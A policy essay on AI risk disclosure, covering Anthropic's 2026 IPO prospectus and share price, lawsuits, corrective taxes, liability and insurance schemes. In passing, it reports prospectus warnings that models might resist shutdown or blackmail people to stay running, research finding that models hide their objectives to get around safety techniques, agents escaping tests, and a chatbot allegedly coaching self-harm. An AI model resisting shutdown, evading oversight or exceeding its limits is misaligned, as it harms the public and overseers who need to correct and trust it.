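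Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) seem to have accepted this limit deliberately. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, they contrast a story about a runaway superintelligence with one about companies competing for profit, and say that only the second belongs in corporate filings. They also expect disclosure to give democratic institutions some leverage, which would help people who own no shares.

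One clear advantage of securities law over SB 53 is that shareholders can sue over a misleading prospectus, and often do, whereas only California's Attorney General can sue over a misleading safety framework. Strauss and colleagues count 14 US class actions in 2024 over false or misleading statements about AI, up from 7 in 2023.

However, most of these rules apply only to companies with publicly traded shares or very many shareholders. A 2012 law raised one of the thresholds from 500 shareholders to 2,000 and excluded employees paid in stock from the count. An investment vehicle with many members counts as a single shareholder. Strauss and colleagues want to reverse these changes, which allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to raise billions without regular public reports. Anthropic has since gone public. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing but doesn't plan one before 2027, according to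 Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*.

Khomyn doubts that more of this information would make AI safer. "Disclosure works when investors can price a risk and choose to avoid it," she writes, and she thinks they can do neither with catastrophic AI risk. The harm would be worldwide and the legal costs too large for insurers, so nobody knows what discount to ask for. Investors can't avoid the risk either, because AI companies now make up so much of the stock and bond markets. An investor who found a fund without them would be protected from a fall in AI shares but still exposed to an engineered pandemic, as would a customer who turned the model down.

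She is right about the worst catastrophes, but her argument is too sweeping for smaller ones, because investors can reasonably guess what a lawsuit or a lost contract would cost. She also says that without government standards, companies will lose money on safety spending. Some of that spending surely pays off, since Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising its caution, and those customers want systems that don't corrupt their records. Her claim does fit precautions that protect only people who have no dealings with the company. For such precautions, she wants mandatory independent testing before release, clear liability for what autonomous agents do, and international agreement on the rules.

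### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic discussed runaway AI in its prospectus, about a year after Strauss and O'Reilly had argued for keeping it out of corporate filings. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages are about risk (Khomyn counts 94). SpaceX, which also develops AI, had devoted 38 of the more than 250 pages in its own prospectus to risk.

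Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation, and people might use them to build weapons. The whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

One of the less dramatic warnings in Anthropic's S-1 may be the most informative. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that the company therefore says it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. Investors usually assume that a company knows more about its product than they do and will learn more over time, whereas Anthropic was warning them that it might come to understand its models less well.

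The length of the risk section is a poor measure of candour. Companies that are about to list usually publish long lists of risks, partly because investors who lose money can't easily sue over a danger the company disclosed. The 93 pages cover both human extinction and the loss of key staff, which comes close to the excessive disclosure that Grossman warned about. But a prospectus is a more serious document than a blog post because, as The State of AI points out, the company's officers and directors have to sign it.

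### What investors paid

On November 10, two weeks after publishing these warnings, Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 per share. Investors ordered more than $500 billion of stock. Anthropic increased the number of shares on offer from 825 million to about 980 million and sold them at $83 each. It raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had ever raised by going public. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price.

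A developer can tell investors that its technology might end humanity and still raise a record sum. If public warnings were enough to cut off a frontier developer's funding, they should have done so in this case.

Investors had heard the warnings before, so we can't conclude that they ignored them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. When a researcher resigned in September and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, Anthropic replied that it had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Investors had probably judged the danger long before they read the prospectus. The rise from $78 to $83 is even weaker evidence that they ignored the warnings, since Anthropic set the range after the warnings were public.

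Nobody can observe what the shares would have cost without the risk of catastrophe. Suppose investors thought there was a 10 percent chance that a catastrophe would make the shares worthless, and discounted them accordingly. Without that risk, they would have paid about $92, or $9 more than they did. A $9 discount would be impossible to find in the data because analysts' valuations differed by more than $200. Morningstar estimated the shares' fair value at $92, while Arete Research set a target of $300.

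The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares it may have to issue later, compared with the $2 trillion that people had discussed in early October. Fear of a catastrophe might explain some of that difference, but so might more ordinary worries about the outlook for AI. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that worries about that outlook pushed the main US share indexes to seven-month lows on the day of the debut.

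### Who controls Anthropic

Shareholders who wanted Anthropic to be more careful could not outvote its founders. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes, according to The Tech Portal. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to provide independent oversight, holds another special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors.

The founders control the company without owning most of it. Amodei owned about 2 percent before the listing, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street*. That stake is worth more than $20 billion at the offer price, so he has plenty of reason to care about the share price.

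Strauss and O'Reilly see structures like this as a shield against accountability. Whether this harms third parties depends on what ordinary shareholders would do with more power. If most of them want the next model sooner, founders who can ignore them are better able to delay it. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh humanity's interests alongside those of shareholders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested this might lead some investors to pay less for the stock. That would make sense if they expected the company to give up some profit to protect other people.

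But the structure protects third parties only as long as the founders and trustees want it to. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public benefit, so the imagined hospital could not sue unless it owned enough shares.

### How the shares have moved on safety news

OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded when AI agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026. Meta was, but it makes nearly all its money from advertising, so an accident in one of its AI tests would be hard to detect in its share price. Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market are more useful evidence, although other news about the company came out on each of those days.

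| Date | Safety news | Anthropic's shares | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 24 | Employees fear that unreleased models are too dangerous | Down about 6%, closing at $81.91 | Sales by insiders, cheaper rivals, high AI valuations |
| November 30 | Anthropic delays training its next model to improve safety | Up 15.9% to $106.45 | Higher revenue estimate, new demand from index funds |
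| December 3 | Concern about AI-discovered attacks on encryption | Up almost 9%, reaching a record $123.18 | Possible entry into the Nasdaq-100 index |

On the morning of November 24, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported the staff's worries, citing more than two dozen sources. Some of them wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price that day. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) said the cause was not immediately clear. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* doesn't mention the staff's fears and points to competition from cheaper models and the cost of data centres. It also reports that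 a filing the evening before showed Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each selling more than $280 million of shares.

Even if the report did cause the fall, investors may have sold because they expected Anthropic to lose revenue, rather than because they objected to the danger. *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026), an article on the investor site 24/7 Wall St., explained the danger to its readers as lost revenue, because a company earns nothing from a model it holds back. If investors sold for that reason, the falling price gave Anthropic a reason to release the model. A price that falls on safety news can therefore push a developer towards caution or away from it, and the effect can't be determined from the price alone.

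The delay Anthropic announced at the end of the month is a better test, since it was a cautious decision with an obvious downside. Amodei said the first stage of training for the next frontier model would start in January instead of November. An automated report, MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, classified this as negative news for the shares, but they rose sharply. Investors evidently did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster. They might have pushed the price up even further without it, and they might have reacted very differently to a delay of a year.

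The events of December 3 give the most reason to doubt that share prices will protect outsiders. Three days earlier, Anthropic had published research on theoretical attacks against two widely used encryption methods. CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High* links the company's record share price to this research and to a fall of about 11 percent in bitcoin, which relies on encryption for its security. Bitcoin owners lost roughly $130 billion across about 20 million coins, and Anthropic's shareholders gained about the same amount. CoinGape is a cryptocurrency news site and can't establish why either price moved. But if it is right, investors treated evidence that AI could threaten other people's property as good news for the developer.

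Investors can reasonably value a company more highly when it discloses a dangerous capability. A model that finds weaknesses nobody else can find, for example, is worth a lot to customers who want to fix them. Disclosing such a capability may therefore lower the developer's cost of capital, whereas investor discipline requires that cost to rise.

### Why nobody can trade on extinction

The economist Tyler Cowen challenges people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe to bet on it. If they are right, share prices should start to fall before the disaster, so they could make money and win credibility. The Economist answered him in an article that the Hindustan Times published as *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*.

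Investors already trade on the milder dangers. Fear of AI-enabled hacking has helped more than double the share price of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, in six months. A bolder investor could buy contracts that pay out if regional banks, which may be easy targets for hackers, default on their debts. This bet works because a bank can fail while the people who sold the contract survive and pay.

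Suppose an investor who expects human extinction borrows $1,000 of shares and sells them, planning to buy them back for less after a crash. If shares rise by 7 percent a year and humanity is still alive in ten years, she has to pay almost $2,000 to buy them back and return them. If everyone is dead, she can't spend any profit. She gains only if other investors become frightened first and prices fall while there is still time to spend the money. Her bet therefore depends on other investors' opinions, and she could be right about the danger and still lose money if they never changed their minds.

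The optimist can get around this by paying first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone and who must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. This works between two people who trust each other, but it would be hard to do with billions of dollars, because a borrower who expects the world to end has a strong reason to spend the money.

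Share prices leave out the risk of extinction partly because investors can't avoid it by choosing a different asset. If nobody survived, a farm or a government bond would be as worthless as a share in Anthropic. A 10 percent chance of extinction therefore lowers the expected value of all three by the same proportion and gives an investor no reason to prefer one to another. So Anthropic's high share price doesn't show that investors think the technology is safe.

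The risk of an AI catastrophe could raise interest rates, because people who doubt they will be alive in 20 years have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer them more interest. But people who expect AI to make them rich also have less reason to save, so a rise in interest rates could come from either belief.

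## Disclosure as a step towards liability, insurance and corrective taxes

Customers and investors have little reason to make a developer pay for harm to strangers, but a government could charge a corrective tax equal to the expected harm to outsiders, require developers to buy insurance, or help victims sue. All of these need facts that developers have and governments mostly lack. Supporters of disclosure laws can therefore also argue that disclosure has to come first, because even if publishing the facts changes nothing by itself, nobody can set the right tax without them.

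CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* treats disclosure as a step towards insurance. Its first recommendation is a federal database of AI incidents, the cheapest of its four proposals. The other three depend on the database because insurers can't price a risk without knowing how often losses happen and how large they are.

### A tax in the earlier example

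The developer in the earlier example could spend nothing, $1 billion or $5 billion on safety. Spending $5 billion was best for society, but even with well-informed customers the developer spent only $1 billion, because the expected harm to third parties cost it nothing. Now suppose it has to pay a tax equal to that expected harm. The table, in billions of dollars, adds the tax to the costs that the developer and its customers already took into account.

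| Safety spending | Costs without a tax | Correct tax | Total | Tax based on a tenth of the true probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2.4 | 17.6 | 20.0 | 1.76 | 4.16 |
| $1 billion | 2.2 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 0.88 | 3.08 |
| $5 billion | 5.6 | 4.4 | 10.0 | 0.44 | 6.04 |

With the correct tax, the developer spends $5 billion. If the tax authority thinks a catastrophe is ten times less likely than it is, the developer spends $1 billion, just as it would with no tax.

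A tax alone does no better than disclosure alone if the authority has to guess. Without disclosure, customers pay the same price however careful the developer is, so the developer considers only its own losses and the tax. If the guess is ten times too low, its costs at the three levels of safety spending are $3.36 billion, $2.68 billion and $5.84 billion, and it spends $1 billion on safety, the same as under disclosure alone. Combining the tax with disclosure raises safety spending to $5 billion.

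The tax authority needs this information to set the correct tax. That tax would lead the developer to spend $5 billion even if its customers never saw the information, so confidential reports to a government could work as well as public ones.

The authority's estimate of the risk has to be fairly accurate. Going from $1 billion to $5 billion leaves the developer and its customers $3.4 billion worse off before tax, but lowers the correct tax by $4.4 billion. If the authority underestimates the risk by more than about 23 percent, the tax saving is smaller than the $3.4 billion loss and the developer stops at $1 billion.

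Overestimates can instead prevent the release of a model that would benefit society. Suppose the model is worth $20 billion before any of these costs. With $5 billion of safety spending, society would gain $10 billion from its release. A tax ten times too high would come to $44 billion, more than the model is worth, so the developer would abandon it.

The tax also has to fall when the developer takes more care. A flat charge of $17.6 billion on every frontier model would discourage releases, but a developer that released one anyway would have no more reason to make it safe than before.

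A tax avoids the judgment-proof problem because the developer pays before anything goes wrong. It could never pay $880 billion after a catastrophe, but it may well be able to pay $4.4 billion in advance.

Taxing developers on the risk they report also gives them a strong reason to hide bad news. If a developer could persuade the authority that the chance of a catastrophe was 1 percent when it was actually 2 percent, it would save $8.8 billion, far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. Developers that report honestly while nothing depends on their figures may stop doing so once the figures affect their tax.

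### Can anyone calculate the tax?

Current disclosures fall far short of what this calculation needs. The frameworks that SB 53 requires don't have to include a probability or an estimate of the damage, and even a candid developer might not know either.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, favour AI taxes in general but are cautious about a corrective tax on catastrophic risk. A corrective tax should equal the marginal external cost, meaning the harm to others from a little more of the taxed activity, and they point out that this cost is often unknown. For catastrophic AI risk, they call both the probability and the expected harm "inherently speculative".

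A government could tax something easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training. That would make large models more expensive, but developers would owe the same tax if they made a model of the same size safer, and they would pay more for safety research that needed a lot of computing. Faivre and Cen warn that firms would restructure to stay just below a size threshold. Lower taxes for models that score well on safety benchmarks would reward care more directly, though developers might learn to pass the tests without reducing the risk.

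Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits to address the risks of large models. They acknowledge that this would not price any particular harm. A careful developer and a careless one with the same profits would pay the same tax, so neither would have a reason to take more care.

But a tax could come first, and its revenue could pay for gathering the missing information. According to Faivre and Cen, Congress set aside at most $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, in the 2026 budget year. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised about $17 million. Such a levy might also be easier to pass than other AI laws, because the Senate can approve some tax bills with a simple majority.

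Economists disagree about whether even a well-informed authority should rely on taxes. Guerreiro and colleagues think taxes are not enough, but they cite a 2025 paper by Gans that reaches the opposite conclusion in a model of competing technological paths.

Guerreiro and colleagues have also changed their own recommendation. In a January 2024 version of their paper, they found that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if testing was cheap, even when developers couldn't pay for all the harm. In the 2026 version, they recommend a staged approval process instead. Results that depend this much on a model's set-up are a weak basis for choosing one instrument and ruling out the rest.

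### What liability needs

A court needs less information in advance than a tax authority does, because nobody in government has to estimate the probability of harm. The court waits until somebody has suffered harm, works out how much, and orders whoever is responsible to pay. But the developer in the example can pay only $80 billion of a $1,000 billion catastrophe.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that could easily have turned into a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation. These would account for the part of the larger harm for which no victim could ever collect compensation.

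Suppose 100 small accidents of a certain kind happen for every catastrophe. The developer would leave $920 billion of the catastrophe's damages unpaid, so the court would add a hundredth of that, $9.2 billion, to the bill for each small accident. The developer could pay that once but not ten times, and the first bill would give it a strong reason to become more careful.

The right amount of damages depends on how many small accidents happen for each catastrophe, which nobody knows. If there were 1,000, it would be $0.92 billion. Weil's method therefore needs a guess about probability, as a tax does, but a court would make that guess after studying how a real accident happened. Detailed incident reports would help with this, including reports of incidents in which nobody was hurt.

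American courts might not allow such large awards. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the small accident did $50 million of damage, an award of $9.2 billion would be 184 times as much. The method also fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe, because courts will have had no earlier accident to punish.

### Published documents as evidence

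Suppose the hospital sues the developer for negligence. It has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Such claims against software companies have usually been difficult. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* explains that most tort law, the law of civil wrongs, deals with harm in the physical world, and that lawyers have struggled to say what reasonable care means for software. Developers also disclaim liability in their contracts, but the hospital did not sign one.

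A published framework could help the hospital show what reasonable care would have been. If the developer promised to test its model's hacking ability before release and didn't, the hospital could point to the broken promise. If four competitors describe a precaution that the developer's framework leaves out, the hospital could argue that a reasonable company would have taken it. A developer that mentioned the danger in its release report can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

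These documents are much less useful for proving causation. The hospital would still have to show that the attacker used this developer's model, and probably that the attack would have failed without it. The developer's internal records might settle that. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, but a court may still be able to order a developer to hand over its copies.

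Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, so the hospital has to sue under older law and use the disclosures as evidence.

Liability makes a company's disclosures more valuable to victims, who can use them as evidence, but a company that expects this may write less down. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a similar problem in cybersecurity, where insurers may avoid collecting detailed information about incidents in case plaintiffs obtain it. A law that specified what developers must record would reduce this problem, but SB 53 leaves most of that choice to the developers.

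### The lawsuit of November 2026

Four nonprofit groups are already trying to use AI developers' warnings against them in court. On November 12, 2026, the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The groups want a court order barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its current best model.

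*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the complaint cites a filing made two days earlier, in which Anthropic warned investors about the limits of insurance. The complaint thus uses a document written to inform shareholders as evidence on behalf of people who may own no shares. However, much of its other evidence comes from interviews and public remarks by executives, which no disclosure law required.

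The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Athrappully adds that they appeal to the state's policy of promoting safe frontier AI, which may bring some of SB 53's purpose into court through another law. The groups also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously. That law could matter a great deal to a hospital attacked by an AI agent that nobody had told to attack it.

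Private plaintiffs in unfair-competition cases have to show that they themselves lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to address the dangers, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. A judge may or may not accept that as a loss. Even if the groups win, courts applying this law can generally order defendants to stop a practice and return money, but not to pay damages. So the suit could freeze development, but it would not make developers pay for the harm they cause.

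Moran reported that the case was still open when Anthropic's shares began trading a week later. State governments have made similar demands. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was also undecided in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They are seeking financial penalties and want to stop the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

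### Making developers buy insurance

Under compulsory insurance, insurers with their own money at stake would take over the tax authority's calculation. An insurer covering the $880 billion of harm to third parties would expect to lose money if it charged less than the correct tax.

No insurer is likely to write that policy, given the limits Anthropic warned its investors about. Cover is scarce even for more ordinary claims. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much insurance as it might need for potential lawsuits.

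In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, proposes a mandate designed around this problem. A few leading developers would have to buy cover only for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally from a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The law would bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they cover, because a developer that insures itself has not passed the risk to anyone.

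The proposal is market-based but favours a monopoly, because insurers that compete for customers sometimes charge too little for a risk, and a monopoly would be under less pressure to do so. The members of a mutual would also pay for one another's accidents, so each would want to know if another was being careless.

A mutual whose members are all optimists may charge too little because they sincerely believe the danger is small, so outsiders would need to see how it reached its estimates. Insurance also creates moral hazard, because an insured company has less to lose from an accident. The mutual would have to use inspections and lower premiums for safer developers to encourage more care than the cover discouraged.

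In an earlier paper, Trout (2024) proposed that the government provide the insurance itself and charge each developer according to its risk. A government can pay for much larger disasters than any insurer can. But he acknowledges that governments are also judgment-proof when the risk is existential.

### How the sequence worked in cybersecurity

Disclosure has led to lawsuits and then to insurance before. In 2002 California passed a law that made companies tell residents when somebody had stolen their personal information. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, people who would otherwise never have known about a theft then began to sue. By 2015 the average company that suffered a breach spent $1.07 million on lawyers, more than six times what it spent on notifying people. Companies wanted protection from these costs, so insurers began to sell it.

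That much supports the sequencing argument, but the last step mostly failed. The US government had hoped insurers would discover which security measures worked and charge less to companies that used them. Instead, insurers sent out long questionnaires, which can't show whether a company has set up its encryption properly. Most insurers ended up basing premiums on revenue and industry, so companies that improved their security paid much the same as before. Insurers didn't expect the wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020. In 2022, after 20 years, the federal government passed a law to collect reports of cyberattacks itself.

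Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to follow the same pattern. They want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests now, rather than wait for insurers to do so.

The comparison with cyber insurance is a serious warning, but a specialised AI insurer might assess risk better than cyber insurers have. A cyber insurer has too many customers to afford sending engineers to study each one. A mutual with five customers and premiums in the billions could keep engineers at every developer all year. But cyber insurers had thousands of real claims to learn from and still found the risk hard to price, while an insurer of AI catastrophes would start with none.

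### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers already estimate losses from hypothetical disasters. Since 2017, most American insurers that cover terrorism have had to take part in a yearly exercise run by the Treasury Department. The Treasury describes an attack in detail, and each insurer estimates what it would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, hijackers blow up a cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. In another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, estimated losses came to more than $240 billion.

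Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, want a similar exercise for AI. The terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year, so the price is no objection. They concede that AI disasters might be worldwide and set off further disasters, which would make the losses much harder to estimate than those from one attack in one city. They expect the scenarios to be useful even if the loss estimates are rough, because thinking through a disaster suggests ways to prevent it.

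A corrective tax needs both the losses from a catastrophe and its probability, and in this exercise insurers would estimate only the losses. In the running example, they might establish that a catastrophe would cost outsiders $880 billion without learning whether its probability was 2 percent or 0.2 percent. Disclosure would still help, because people who know what unreleased models can do will write more realistic scenarios.

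Catastrophe bonds could in principle supply a probability of disaster, since investors would bet money on whether one happens. Under the plan in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), investors put money into a separate fund and the developer pays them a high yearly return. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays out and the investors lose their money. The cash is already in the fund, so the payment doesn't depend on whether the developer goes bankrupt.

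The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money each year. Because the risk is so uncertain, they would want to earn that 2 percent plus another four to six times as much, or 10 to 14 percent a year in all. Developers with better scores on an independent safety index would pay less. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million, which might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

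Suppose the developer in the running example has to buy such bonds, a catastrophe would wipe out their full value, and investors charge the expected loss plus a premium of five times that amount. The yearly charge would be 6 percent if the developer spent $1 billion on safety and 3 percent if it spent $5 billion. Spending $5 billion leaves the developer and its customers $3.4 billion worse off before counting the saving on the bonds. For that saving to offset the loss in a single year, the bonds would have to cover about $113 billion, more than 20 times the largest market projected in the proposal.

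A tax authority couldn't estimate the risk accurately enough from the price of the bonds either. Investors might charge 12 percent because they see a 2 percent risk and want five times that on top, or because they see a 4 percent risk and want twice that on top. The tax in the example stops working if the estimate is about a quarter too low, and an estimate based on bond prices could easily be wrong by half.

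A bond also needs a precise definition of the disaster. Payment could depend on a court awarding damages, which is accurate but slow. It could instead depend on a measurable event, such as an AI gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of resources, but it is hard to know in advance which events will matter. Basing payment on industry-wide losses avoids arguments about blame, but makes careful developers help pay for losses caused by careless ones.

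The proposal would require developers to publish technical measures of risk and accept outside audits. The bonds therefore depend on much better disclosure than California's SB 53 now requires.

No bond or insurance policy can pay anybody after human extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of AI destroying humanity, has therefore suggested "apocalypse insurance", in which developers would pay in advance the people they put at risk. If each life is valued at $10 million, as in America, a developer that created a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would owe $10 per person, or $80 billion in total. At a 1 percent chance, it would owe $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year.

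In practice, apocalypse insurance would ban all but the tiniest risks. Its moral advantage is that the money would go to the people in danger, including those who can't vote where the developer is based. But a regulator would have to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-100,000 risk, and no test of an AI model is nearly that precise.

### Letting developers choose

So far the government has had to collect the information, but it might instead get developers to reveal it by offering them a choice. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer starts from the problem that a regulator often can't observe a company's true costs or motives, and that the company knows this and behaves strategically.

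A reader's summary on the blog aritang describes two options for a developer. It can give a certified auditor full access in return for lighter rules, or it can keep its secrets and be strictly liable for any harm, meaning it must pay even if it was careful. A safe company should be happy to accept the audit, while a dangerous one would fear it and choose liability, so the regulator could tell from the choice which companies to examine.

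This is clever, but it works badly for harm that a company can't pay for. If the developer in the running example spends nothing on safety, full liability should cost it $20 billion on average, but its limited assets reduce that to $1.6 billion. It may well choose the liability track to escape the auditor. Compulsory insurance on that track would help, to the extent that insurers would sell it. The scheme also assumes that a company knows whether it is dangerous, but a developer that has never tested its model properly may choose the audit in good faith.

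Dean Ball's 2025 draft of a federal bill would have combined transparency requirements with ordinary common-law liability, which judges develop case by case, and blocked other state AI rules for three years. Courts could have used the disclosures without waiting for a new tax or agency. Some free-market analysts prefer ordinary liability for another reason. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* argues that special penalties for AI would deter people from using it and favour large organisations over start-ups and nonprofits.

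The three-year bar is harder to reconcile with the sequencing argument. If the first year of disclosures revealed an urgent danger, states would have to wait two more years or persuade Congress to act.

Ball's other plan, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), would reduce developers' liability in exchange for oversight. The government would license and supervise private bodies, which would certify developers that volunteered. Certified developers would get protection from tort claims when customers misused their models.

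That could be bad for the imagined hospital. If the criminal who attacked it was a customer of a certified developer, the hospital might lose its claim against the only party with any money. Any extra safety the certifier required could still leave the hospital better off, because preventing an attack is better than suing over one, but only if certifiers are strict. Developers would choose their own certifier, and they have good reason to prefer a lenient one. Weil similarly objects to letting developers pick their auditors, and would require liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk loses money by getting it wrong.

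### Does disclosure have to come first?

A government could also start with a tax and let developers reduce it by supplying information. Suppose every frontier model were presumed to carry the highest risk and taxed $17.6 billion unless its developer proved that the risk was lower. A developer that had spent $5 billion on safety would save $13.2 billion by proving its model's lower risk. This is the logic of unravelling, except that the law would set the penalty for silence, so disclosure wouldn't depend on customers being suspicious.

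A developer can't prove that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5 percent, because nobody knows how to measure it. If the authority accepted weak evidence, every developer would get the discount, and if it accepted none, the tax would become a flat charge that doesn't reward precautions. A modest version still seems workable, with a fixed charge on large models and discounts for precautions that an auditor can check, such as secure storage of model weights and isolated test environments.

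The order in which these remedies are introduced matters because delay is dangerous. CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1 percent a year, there would be about an 18 percent chance of at least one in the next 20 years. A remedy introduced afterwards might prevent a second catastrophe, but it would be useless if the first had killed everyone. Taxing a developer also wouldn't recover a dangerous model's weights once somebody had copied them.

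Disclosure might also use up the political will for stronger measures. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog (2023) told a Senate committee that "AI half-measures" such as transparency are vital but risk giving the impression "that lawmakers have done enough". California partly fits his warning, since SB 53 left out the liability in SB 1047. But SB 1047 had already been vetoed, so disclosure did not displace the stricter bill. Illinois has since added yearly audits, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. On this evidence, a disclosure law doesn't stop governments from going further, although a three-year bar on state rules would.

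*Radical Optionality* answers the worry about delay by arguing that gathering information now keeps later options open. A government that collects incident reports and hires people who understand them can move quickly if the danger proves real, and will have imposed little burden if it doesn't. This is a good reason to start collecting information before knowing which remedy will follow, but a weaker reason to postpone the remedy, because a government that knows exactly what to do may still need years to pass a law.

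Legislators could shorten that delay by writing the next step into the disclosure law. The International Center for Law & Economics wants future AI rules to expire unless legislators renew them. A disclosure law could do the reverse and schedule compulsory insurance or a tax to begin on a certain date, or after a certain kind of incident, unless the legislature votes to stop it. Developers would then have a reason to produce convincing evidence of safety before the deadline, and anyone who wanted only disclosure would have to win a vote.
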